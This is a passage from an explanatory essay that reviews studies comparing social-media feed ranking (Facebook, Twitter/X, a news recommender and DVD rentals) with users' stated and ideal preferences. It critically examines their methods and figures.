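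An earlier version of the study, in Davenport's *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (2022), also shows that News Feed only weakly followed users' ratings. The rank correlation between feed position and rating was 0.11 for own-group posts and 0.07 for out-group posts, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. These figures understate how well Facebook predicts what people want, because users rated only posts that had already made it into the first 60, and excluding lower-ranked posts tends to weaken the correlation.

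Agan and colleagues repeated the audit in India with 200 users and defined groups by religion, mostly Hindu and Muslim. The table shows the own-group advantage in slots, adjusted for users' ratings, with standard errors in brackets. The middle row gives more weight to types of people who were scarce in the US sample, which was young, mostly female and about 40% Asian.

| Own-group advantage (slots) | News Feed | People You May Know |
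|---|---|---|
| US | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| US, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) |
| India | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

The theory predicts a difference between the two products. The pattern of results fits, since News Feed has a statistically significant own-group advantage in all three rows and People You May Know has none, but a significant result for one product and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two differ. In the original US sample, the difference is 1.4 slots, far more than chance would produce. It is about 0.8 slots in the reweighted sample (standard error about 0.6) and about 1.0 in India (standard error about 0.5). These calculations treat the estimates for the two products as independent, which is only roughly right. The Indian data clearly replicate the News Feed result but provide weaker evidence that People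 You May Know is different. The Indian gap also nearly disappears when the outcome is whether a post makes the first ten.

### What else differs between the two products

Even if the difference between News Feed and People You May Know is real, it might not be due to automatic behaviour. Davenport gives this as the reason for running the film experiments. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, while People You May Know ranks people the user might want to add. The two products probably use different data and have different goals, and nobody outside Facebook knows exactly how either works.

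A friend recommender might rely heavily on mutual friends. In the US sample, out-group suggestions had an average of 24.4 mutual friends, compared with 21.9 for own-group suggestions. If Facebook ranked people with more mutual friends higher, that would push out-group suggestions up the list and could hide an own-group bias that came from users' behaviour.

The ratings also measured different things. For News Feed, users rated how much they wanted to see a post, but for People You May Know, they rated how familiar they were with a person, which isn't the same as wanting that person as a friend. Most people know a former boss or an ex-partner well, but may not want to see either in their feed. Familiarity could also reflect some of the bias the study was looking for. People who have spent years mixing mainly with their own group will recognize more of the own-group suggestions, so adjusting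 for familiarity will make a ranking that favours those suggestions look neutral. Asking "Would you like to add this person?" would have made the comparison fairer.

News Feed's own-group advantage might reflect closeness. People may have closer friendships within their own group, and Facebook may rank close friends' posts higher because users tend to comment on them. A person might think before commenting on a close friend's wedding photos, yet rate them no higher than an acquaintance's funny story. Agan and colleagues checked part of this explanation by asking 120 users how they knew each poster. Without relatives' posts, the own-group advantage was still 1.16 slots, so relatives don't account for it. The users also said how well they knew each poster, but the reported check separates only family from everyone else.

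The results may not apply to other kinds of groups either. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics on Twitter, where ranking posts by what users said they wanted favoured the users' own side more than ranking by engagement did.

Agan and colleagues also compare the own-group share of the posts people wanted, saw and engaged with:

- Among the posts that users most wanted to see, 44.7% were own-group.
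- Among the first ten posts in the feed, 50.5% were own-group.
- Among the ten posts that users had most recently reacted to or commented on, 59.9% were own-group.

They see this as another double penalty, in which News Feed shows people fewer out-group posts than they want and people then engage with even fewer. If they are right, this would be good evidence that engagement is more biased against out-group posts than people's stated wishes are.

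The three shares aren't fully comparable, however. The first two come from 654 users and the third from only 102, who had engaged with posts from earlier feeds. The first two also seem to include posts by companies, which don't belong to anyone's group. Going by the paper's other figures, own-group posts made up about 60% of the posts by people in the top-rated quarter and 63% of those in the first ten places. The gap between what users wanted and what News Feed showed them would then be about three points instead of six. It isn't clear whether the 59.9% also includes posts by companies. If it doesn't, people engaged with own-group posts no more than you'd expect from their share of the first ten places.

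### Can we trust what people said they wanted?

The audit relies on people reporting honestly which posts they want to see. Users might have overstated how much they wanted to see out-group friends' posts to avoid seeming prejudiced. This social desirability bias was a particular risk because users gave their ratings aloud to a research assistant who could see their screen. If it did affect the ratings, News Feed's ranking might have matched what users wanted better than their ratings did.

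Agan and colleagues give three replies, one of which is that participants didn't know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them at the end what they thought its purpose was, nobody mentioned race or anything like it. This is good evidence that few people were deliberately hiding a prejudice, though someone can be a little kinder to an out-group friend without thinking about why.

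They also say that to hide a bias, people would have to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. But people would need a tally only to make the averages match exactly. Someone could instead add a point whenever a post came from an out-group friend. The averages did match closely, but that could have happened by coincidence if people were adding points this way.

Their third reply is that social desirability should have affected both products equally, so it can't explain why only News Feed looked biased. This would be a strong argument if users had answered the same question about both. Saying that you don't want to see a Black friend's post might feel awkward, but saying that you don't recognize someone isn't. The pressure to give an acceptable answer was probably greater for News Feed, where the study found a gap between ratings and ranking.

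The first reply makes deliberate misreporting unlikely to be the main explanation. People may instead sincerely want to be equally interested in everyone's posts, and rate them accordingly, even though they enjoy some more than others. The ratings would then be closer to an ideal preference, and whether News Feed was wrong to depart from them would depend on whether people endorse that ideal or what they actually enjoy.

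### Correcting for automatic behaviour

If quick behaviour is more biased than considered behaviour, a platform could try to measure and remove the bias. Agan and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The simpler method uses surveys. The platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see certain posts, and trains a model to predict how much higher people rate a post than their clicks would suggest. It then adds the predicted difference to every post's score. The platform doesn't need to know anyone's race or religion, or decide in advance which groups to protect. If clicks understate the value of out-group friends' posts, and the available features can identify those posts, the model will learn to predict the gap.

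The other method needs no survey of preferences. It uses two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, and extends the trend between them to estimate what people would do if they weren't biased at all. Let c₁ be how often people perform the more automatic behaviour and c₂ how often they perform the less automatic one, with biases b₁ and b₂. The estimate is then approximately

unbiased rate = c₂ + (c₂ − c₁) × b₂ / (b₁ − b₂)

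For the out-group post in the earlier example, the rate was 0.67 with a bias of 0.3 and 0.71 with a bias of 0.1. Reducing the bias by 0.2 raised the rate by 0.04, so removing the remaining 0.1 should raise it by another 0.02. This gives 0.73, which is the rate for an equally valuable own-group post.

A platform wouldn't know the size of either bias, though. If it mistakenly thought that the less automatic behaviour had a bias of 0.2, it would estimate an unbiased rate of about 0.80 and rank the out-group post above an equally good own-group post. Agan and colleagues suggest using psychological surveys to measure how automatic each behaviour is. They surveyed 576 people who used platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Twitter, and found large differences in how carefully people said they decided to do different things on the same platform. But a platform that knows people like posts more automatically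 than they comment on them still doesn't know how much more biased the likes are.

The method also assumes that the two behaviours would be the same if neither were automatic, but people can have different reasons for each. They might watch a recipe video to the end and have nothing to say about it, or write a careful reply to a post they wish they had never seen. If a platform treated replies as the more considered signal, it would conclude that people undervalue posts that start arguments, such as those mocking their political party, and would rank those posts higher.

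Agan and colleagues offer these proposals as illustrations and don't test them. In a fairly simple first test, researchers could record two behaviours, such as opening a review and picking a film, from people choosing films in a hurry. They could then apply the correction and check whether it brings the ranking closer to the choices of people who had plenty of time.

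## Experiments that recommend what people say they ideally want

A platform that distrusts its users' quick reactions could ask them what they would ideally choose and recommend that, instead of trying to correct the reactions. This matters only if people's ideals differ predictably from their choices. Some of the older evidence that they do comes from films.

### Choosing films for now and for later

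In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) compared people who chose several films at once, mostly to watch later, with people who chose one film at a time. Those who chose ahead picked more highbrow films. With lottery tickets, people choosing ahead were likewise more willing to wait for a prize draw, while people choosing one at a time leaned towards instant-win tickets.

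The usual explanation is that an immediate reward tempts people more than a distant one. But people also like variety when they choose several things together, which the experiments also found. Someone who would pick a comedy every night might take two comedies and a documentary if asked to choose three films at once. That would raise the number of highbrow choices without any conflict between impulse and reflection.

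Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the effect in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered queue of films they wanted, had up to three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. The queue order therefore shows which films people preferred in advance, and the return order shows roughly which they chose to watch first. The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

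The researchers had 145 people rate a sample of films for short-term and long-term value, then used genre, age and other features to predict where every film in the catalogue fell on a scale from "want" to "should". *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, was at the "should" end, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the "want" end.

Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. A film one standard deviation further towards "should" was kept about 2% longer, or roughly six hours on an average rental of 12 days. Even between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator*, the predicted difference is only a day and a half. When customers rented two films in a row, they returned them in the opposite order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% if it was less of one. Milkman and colleagues estimated this difference at 1.3 percentage points after adjusting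 for the customer and the films' lengths.

These figures probably understate the effect, because the second film often arrived after the customer had watched the first, so the customer could not watch them in the other order. Streaming might also produce a bigger gap, since every tempting alternative is available at once. Still, Morewedge and colleagues describe Netflix users who save highbrow films and stream lowbrow shows, which suggests a much stronger tendency than the one at Quickflix.

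The extra holding time shrank as customers gained experience. Milkman and colleagues think customers were learning about their own impatience, and that this change counts against the explanation that they were sensibly saving serious films for the right evening. Customers may also have got better at renting serious films they would enjoy.

Read and colleagues ended their paper by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. The rental records can't answer this because they show when people returned a film, not whether they were glad they watched it. To find out, researchers would have to give people what they ideally want and ask them about it afterwards.

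### Two recommenders for news articles

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did this with news articles. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts that linked to articles. For each one, participants answered four questions on 100-point scales: how likely they were to read the article now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it, and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to read it. (The capitals are from the questions.)

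The researchers then set aside ten articles, chosen because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. For each article, they trained one random forest to predict a person's actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, using that person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average, but the article with the highest prediction was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

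In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave "read now" and "save for later" answers about the 42 articles. Each then received one recommendation from the set of ten. Random assignment determined whether it was the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

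The two recommenders picked the same article for roughly four people in ten, if the three groups were about equal in size. They would probably agree more often on an ordinary feed, because the articles in this study were selected for divergent ratings. Since the recommenders often agreed, the main comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, covers only the 2,504 people for whom they picked different articles. For these people, the ideal recommender more often suggested personal finance tips, while the actual recommender more often suggested a story about a paternity scandal.

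| Outcome (7-point scale unless marked) | Actual | Ideal | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | |
| *Before reading* | | | |
| Recommendation is helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Recommendation would make me better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | +0.36 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
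| *After reading* | | | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's test statistics, assuming the two groups were equal in size. All the differences are statistically significant. Khambatta and colleagues also predicted that the actual recommender would make people keener to read similar articles in future, but this was the only one of their 11 predictions that failed.

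People got less enjoyment from the articles recommended to match their ideals, but felt better off for having read them. Clicks fell by nearly a quarter, from 52% to 40%, which the paper's abstract understates as "somewhat fewer clicks".

### What the clicks and ratings mean

A "click" in this experiment meant choosing to read the recommended article instead of one the researchers would pick at random from the set of ten. Participants couldn't scroll past or leave. In the ideal group, 60% chose the random pick, even though their recommended article was based on what they said they would ideally read. In the actual group, 48% chose the random pick.

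Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had accepted it. This was a sensible way to keep the two groups comparable, but on a real platform an article benefits only the people who open it. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that 1 on the "better off" scale means no benefit, that people who decline an article get nothing, and that those who accept it benefit as much as the average reader. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the average benefit then gives 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 per recommendation for the ideal recommender and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual one, which are nearly equal. The same calculation for time well spent gives 1.30 for the ideal recommender and 1.49 for the actual one, so the actual recommender does better on that measure.

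These assumptions are crude. Someone who declines an article may do something better instead, which is why the best recommendation in Anwar and colleagues' model is sometimes one that the user will ignore. Khambatta and colleagues found no sign that the benefits depended on having chosen the article, though this evidence is weaker than the main comparison because people who accept a finance article probably differ from those who accept one about a scandal. But the averages in the table describe what happens when people have to read what they are given, and people using a feed can skip what it recommends.

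The "better off" question also may not measure anything beyond the ideal itself. A person who says they would ideally read about personal finance presumably already believes that reading about it is good for them. The ideal group led by 0.69 points on this question before reading and by 0.71 points afterwards, so two minutes with the article barely changed the gap. People may have predicted the benefit correctly, or they may have judged the article by its topic both times. Asking them a month later whether they had used any of the tips would help distinguish these explanations.

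Effects were smallest on the measures closest to a decision. People in the ideal group said they would pay 35 cents a month more, but the question was hypothetical, they answered it before reading, and nearly half the participants in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing. The stated likelihood of using the service again was 0.09 SD higher in the ideal group, but below the middle of the scale in both groups. Participants had no chance to come back, so the experiment did not measure retention.

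The test also somewhat favored the ideal recommender. Among people in the training study whose two recommendations would have differed, the ideal recommender's article scored 15 points higher than the actual recommender's on how much they ideally wanted to read it (65 against 50). It scored only 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to read it (52 against 57, with the gap calculated before rounding). That loss could be larger with a different set of articles.

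### Neither recommender learned from engagement

Khambatta and colleagues present the recommender aimed at actual preferences as a stand-in for the algorithms that platforms use now. But it learned from answers to a question about what people wanted, and its inputs were answers too, so a ranker trained on behaviour might have chosen differently. For example, someone may read a story about a paternity scandal to the end and still give it 20 out of 100 when asked how much they actually want to read it. The recommender did get more people to choose its article, which suggests that it leaned in the same direction as an engagement-based one, though how far is unknown.

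Because the experiment compares two kinds of self-report, it is much better evidence on whether people's ideals differ from their other stated wants than on automatic behaviour. Participants in the training study gave both ratings in the same sitting, with no time limit, so haste probably doesn't explain the difference. Many people apparently know, when they stop to think, that they want to read one thing but wish they wanted another, and on reflection they might endorse either.

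The ideals also varied less from person to person than the paper's emphasis on "unique ideals" suggests. Recommending everyone the single article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1, and personalizing the choice raised this to 68.3. Personalizing helped about twice as much for actual preferences, raising the average from 52.5 to 59.1. People's ideals may be similar because they largely agree about what is worth reading. If so, an editor who chose the same articles for everyone could provide most of the ideal recommender's benefit.

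A more direct test would let people browse freely, record what they open and how long they spend on it, and train a third recommender on those records. Participants could then use each recommender for a few weeks, reading only what they chose to. This would show whether the ideal recommender keeps its advantage when people are free to ignore its recommendations.

### Curating a news feed for someone else

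*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) comes a little closer to this because it recorded engagement. The researchers gave Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, and told them to react instinctively while a timer ran. Four posts came from high-quality sources, such as established news outlets, fact-checkers and science pages, and four came from conspiracy, hyper-partisan or otherwise unreliable sources. Participants then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

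Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. We would expect this if people want reliable news but react impulsively to unreliable news. However, the researchers kept only people who engaged with a low-quality type of post and then gave that type no more than one coin, so the sample was bound to show a mismatch between engagement and values. They interviewed 20 such people and deliberately excluded four who showed no mismatch, because they wanted to study how people explain the mismatch and took its existence as established.

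The definition of a gap was also easy to meet, and 34 of the 38 people who got that far in the survey met it. Participants could like any number of posts but had only ten coins to divide among eight posts. Someone who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give six posts a single coin each, including at least two of the low-quality ones. If the researchers applied their test to each type of source separately, a person who liked everything in the mock feed and divided the coins this way would count as having a gap, despite having no preference either way.

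In the interviews, participants acted as the algorithm. Each picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that user's feed, and then ranked or removed posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with an "engagement-maximizing" feed that ordered the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

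To measure how similar two feeds were, Kim and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, where users are most likely to look. It compares the first item in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and records the share of items in common each time. The score is a weighted average of those shares:

overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

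Here A₁ is the share of posts the two lists have in common when we count only the first post in each, A₂ is the share when we count the first two, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose the engagement feed is A, B, C, D and p is 0.5. A feed that swaps only the last two posts has shares of 1, 1, 2/3 and 1. A feed in reverse order has shares of 0, 0, 2/3 and 1. If we scale the scores so that identical lists get 1, the feed with the swap scores 0.96 and the reversed feed scores 0.16.

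The feeds that participants curated overlapped with the engagement feed about 0.67 SD less than random feeds did. Any two orderings of the same 15 posts overlap somewhat by chance, so an overlap below the random baseline means that participants tended to demote or remove the posts that had drawn the most engagement. The posts they ranked highest came from more trustworthy and credible sources.

All 20 curated feeds were compared with a single ordering of 15 posts, though, so the result depends heavily on which few posts were at the top. That ordering leaned right politically, while the curated feeds leaned left and only four participants were Republicans, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary political disagreement. The engagement counts also came from the whole Facebook audience, which would have favored posts from pages with many followers. A deployed feed instead predicts what each user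 will do, so its ordering for any of these participants could have been quite different.

### Wants and norms

The participants curated for a persona to reduce social desirability bias, which could also have affected the ratings that users gave aloud in Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit. People may be more candid about an invented user's feed than about their own. But the persona also changes what they are being asked, because people can honestly want different things for someone else than for themselves. Someone buying books for a nephew, for example, will probably choose more educational ones than they would take on holiday themselves.

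The participants' reasons seem to reflect this kind of choice. One wanted the persona to see both sides and form their own opinions. Another thought it would be good for the persona to consider what most people believed. Accuracy came up in 11 of the 20 interviews and entertainment in only five, although few people use Instagram mainly to check facts. Kim and colleagues say they wanted judgments about what should guide a feed's design, and they acknowledge that personas may have led participants to reason less like they would about their own feeds.

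People may well prescribe political balance for others but want less of it for themselves. Kim and colleagues found that the curated feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, and suggest that ranking by stated preferences could encourage exposure to a range of views. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds, ranking by their answers favoured the users' own political side more than engagement-based ranking did. The two studies differ in many other ways, which could also explain the contrast.

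Some evidence points in the other direction. Participants' coin allocations for their own ideal feeds were more similar to the feeds they curated than to the engagement feed. This suggests they had some consistent view of what a good feed contains, although that view could be a norm they apply to everyone, including themselves.

Four of the 20 participants produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose. One of these reasoned that a company would want people to stay on the site for as long as possible, which is a fair answer from someone told to act as a recommendation system designer. The other two wanted to build educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, and more time to reflect wouldn't have given them that information.

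Participants generally said they were happier with the curated feeds, but they had just spent much of an hour building them. They also seem to have known the other feed's purpose, since one described it as trying to stir up controversy to increase engagement. We would learn more if participants used each feed for a week without being told which was which.

### What people think platforms should amplify

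Opinion surveys about platforms are an even less direct measure of what people want in their own feeds. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) asked 511 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, what kinds of content go viral on social media and what kinds should. Most thought that divisive, negative and outraged content and misinformation are likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should but usually doesn't. These views varied little with politics, demographics or how much people used social media.

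Respondents' beliefs about what spreads match measurements on at least one point. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that whether a post was about opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did.

The agreement about what should spread is harder to interpret because words like "misinformation" and "divisive" already imply disapproval, so hardly anyone will say they want more of either. Two people on opposite sides of an argument can both want less divisive content and each mean the other's posts. For this reason, Kim and colleagues asked about specific posts instead of using such labels.

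When people say what should go viral, they are also saying what should appear in everyone's feeds. Someone who loves celebrity gossip may think society would be better off if less of it spread, but still want to see it themselves. Another person may want explanations of monetary policy to reach millions of people without wanting to read one. These views are consistent, but a platform can't infer from them what either person would be glad to see in their own feed.

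Views like these could still be a good reason to change a ranking formula. People are entitled to care about what a platform does to public debate, just as they can support a speed limit that slows them down. But this is a different reason from giving each user what they want, and a platform that relied on it might leave its users less satisfied, though it wouldn't have to. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a study using Bluesky in which two alternatives to engagement-based ranking showed people less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience.

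## Audits comparing Twitter and X feeds with users' ratings and values

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants curated feeds from 15 posts that researchers had picked. An audit instead records what a platform's own algorithm shows real users, without access to its code or data. Twitter is convenient to audit because researchers can collect its ranked and reverse-chronological feeds from the same person at the same moment. One team did this and asked users about each post, while another compared the posts with users' personal values.

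### What users said about the tweets

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the person's reverse-chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, so a typical participant judged about 18. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

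Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the opposite side, and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. These answers are the study's proxy for endorsement.

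| | Chronological | Engagement-based | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing any anger | 18% | 26% | +0.47 |
| Political tweets hostile to the opposite side | 37% | 44% | +0.24 |
| Political tweets that made readers feel worse about their out-group | 34% | 38% | −0.17 |
| Tweets that users wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% | +0.06 |
| Political tweets that users wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% | −0.18 |

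The percentages are based on simplified answers, whereas the effects use the full scales. For hostility and feelings about the out-group (the other political side), the effects also count every non-political tweet as zero. The SD measures how much average answers vary between users, so a moderate effect in SD can be small on the original scale. The largest of the five effects, on anger, is an increase of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 4.

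The engagement-based feed increased all four emotions that readers reported, including anger (0.27 SD) and happiness (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less of the negative emotions, reasoning that platforms test their rankers for retention and that people come back to things that make them feel good. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and its labels also showed more anger in the engagement-based feed (0.55 SD), so the anger result doesn't depend only on how participants read other people's moods.

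The effect on feelings about the out-group is harder to interpret. Participants answered immediately after reading each tweet, and most political tweets in both feeds left their feelings unchanged. Small changes could add up over thousands of tweets or fade within minutes.

### Better overall, worse on politics

Users wanted slightly more of the tweets in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the result was reversed: users wanted fewer of those in the engagement-based feed, and actively didn't want 22% of them, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Only the result for political tweets supports the statement in Milli and colleagues' abstract that the algorithm seems to underperform in satisfying users' stated preferences.

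If users liked the engagement-based feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, but its tweets overall slightly more, they must have liked its non-political tweets more. The paper's figures imply that about a quarter of the tweets were political. If so, users wanted roughly 63% of the non-political tweets in the chronological feed and 68% of those in the engagement-based feed. That gain of about five percentage points would be about as large as the loss on political tweets, but would apply to about three times as many tweets.

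The chronological feed is a weak baseline, though, because it doesn't predict what users want and favours whoever posts most often. The accounts that appeared in it most were Reuters, the *New York Times* and one that posts shopping deals. A ranker that uses a person's history ought to improve on this by more than two percentage points. On politics, the ranker did worse than the chronological feed.

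The comparison also mixes the effect of reordering tweets from accounts the user follows with the effect of adding tweets from accounts they don't. Users followed the accounts that wrote 69% of the tweets in the chronological feed, which includes reposts by accounts they follow, and 57% of those in the engagement-based feed. A user might like how Twitter ranks tweets from accounts they follow but dislike the tweets it adds from strangers. Splitting the ratings by whether the user followed the tweet's author would show which effect explains the lower ratings of political tweets.

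Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, also complicate the results. They filled 1,387 places in the engagement-based feeds, about 8% of the total, and 151 in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, users were rating some tweets that were in their feeds because of a decision by the company's owner, rather than because the algorithm predicted engagement. Repeating the analysis without his tweets would show how much they affected the results.

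Finally, the extension didn't collect participants' likes or replies, so the audit compares what users want with what an engagement-based ranker showed them, not with what they engaged with. Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, which suggests that it did promote engagement. But the audit can't show whether people would have clicked on or replied to the political tweets they didn't want.

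### A simulated feed based on stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then asked what would happen if a feed followed users' answers, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten tweets with the most points became the person's stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random.

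Users wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so a typical person had about 11 wanted tweets for the ten places in the simulated feed. The feed therefore removed the tweets people didn't want and picked almost at random from the rest.

Users' average rating of this feed was 0.89 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the chronological feed. The higher rating was guaranteed, because the same answers determined both which tweets went into the feed and how well it scored. A real platform would have to predict the answers, and would often be wrong. Some answers would also change if the platform asked again, so even a feed built from last week's answers would score lower this week.

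The feed's effects on other outcomes aren't guaranteed in this way. The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD). The last column is for a variant that subtracts half a point from the score of any tweet that expresses hostility towards the opposite political side.

| Difference from chronological feed | Engagement-based | Stated preference | With hostility penalty |
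|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Selecting tweets by users' stated preferences removed most of the extra anger, partisanship and hostility in the engagement-based feed. The resulting feed still had slightly more of each than the chronological feed, probably because about half the available tweets came from the engagement-based feed.

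The simulated stated-preference feed was less partisan and hostile almost entirely because it showed people fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement-based feed. In Rathje and colleagues' survey, most people said that divisive content shouldn't go viral, but when Milli and colleagues asked about actual tweets, people objected mainly to divisive tweets aimed at their own side. This may be why the stated-preference feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based feed.

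Adding the penalty reduced attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets without lowering users' ratings. This was possible because most people wanted more tweets than the feed had room for. Suppose someone wants 12 tweets, four of them hostile, and the feed has room for ten. Choosing ten at random would include an average of 3.3 hostile tweets. With the penalty, the feed leaves out two of the hostile tweets and shows the other two, and all ten tweets shown are still ones the person said they wanted. The penalty is too small to rank a wanted tweet below one that the person is indifferent to.

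Users seem to lose nothing when the feed drops attacks on their opponents, partly because the rating scale has only three points. If the four hostile tweets were the person's favourites, a "yes" answer would not show it. A seven-point scale might reveal a loss, though a platform could still decide that the loss is worth it.

The choice of tweets was also narrow. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome respectful tweets from the other side, but that there may have been few of these among each user's 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform that could choose from thousands of tweets might satisfy stated preferences without removing tweets from the other side.

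### Why Facebook and Twitter gave opposite results

Feeds that followed users' ratings would have shown them less from their political out-group on Twitter, but more from their racial or religious out-group in Agan and colleagues' Facebook audits.

Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side partly by considered choice. People who notice that they are ignoring friends of another religion may be ashamed of it, but many will readily explain why they don't want to hear from the other party. If so, slowing people down would reduce the favouritism they are ashamed of and leave political favouritism mostly intact. This is plausible, but neither audit varied how much people deliberated, and the two audits differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast.

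- Agan and colleagues classified posts by who had posted them, while Milli and colleagues classified tweets by what they argued. A friend's religion usually has no bearing on their holiday photos, but the political leaning of a tweet is part of its content. Ratings of non-political tweets by supporters of the other party would be a closer match to the Facebook data.
- Twitter users filled in an online form, so they were under less social pressure than the Facebook users, who gave their ratings aloud.
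- People may engage with the two kinds of out-group post in different ways. They might scroll past an acquaintance's baby photos, but stop to argue with a political opponent. A ranker that counts both likes and replies could then push one out-group down and the other up, even if people were equally thoughtful in both cases.

The Twitter data offer some support for the last explanation. Among political tweets shown to left-leaning users, 8% leaned right in the chronological feed and 16% did in the engagement-based feed. For right-leaning users, 21% leaned left in both feeds. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't always favour a user's own group.

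### Comparing feeds with personal values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) judged feeds against people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

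The study uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which fall into four clusters. Conservation covers tradition, following rules and the security of society. Self-transcendence includes caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The other two are openness to change and self-enhancement. Participants reported their own values. The researchers identified the values in posts with a language model trained on people's judgments, adjusting for people's frequent disagreement about which values a post expresses.

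The study measured amplification only among posts from accounts the participant followed, whereas the comparison in Milli and colleagues' audit also included posts from accounts the participant didn't follow. A regression estimated whether posts expressing a given value were more or less likely than others to appear in the For You feed. X amplified posts expressing conservation values most (coefficient 0.133) and those expressing openness to change slightly (0.034). It demoted posts expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054).

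For each participant, Epstein and colleagues then ranked the 19 values by how much the person cared about them and by how much X amplified them, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. This is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for the values in posts from followed accounts and for the values in posts that people liked, reposted or replied to.

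| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the For You feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What it amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

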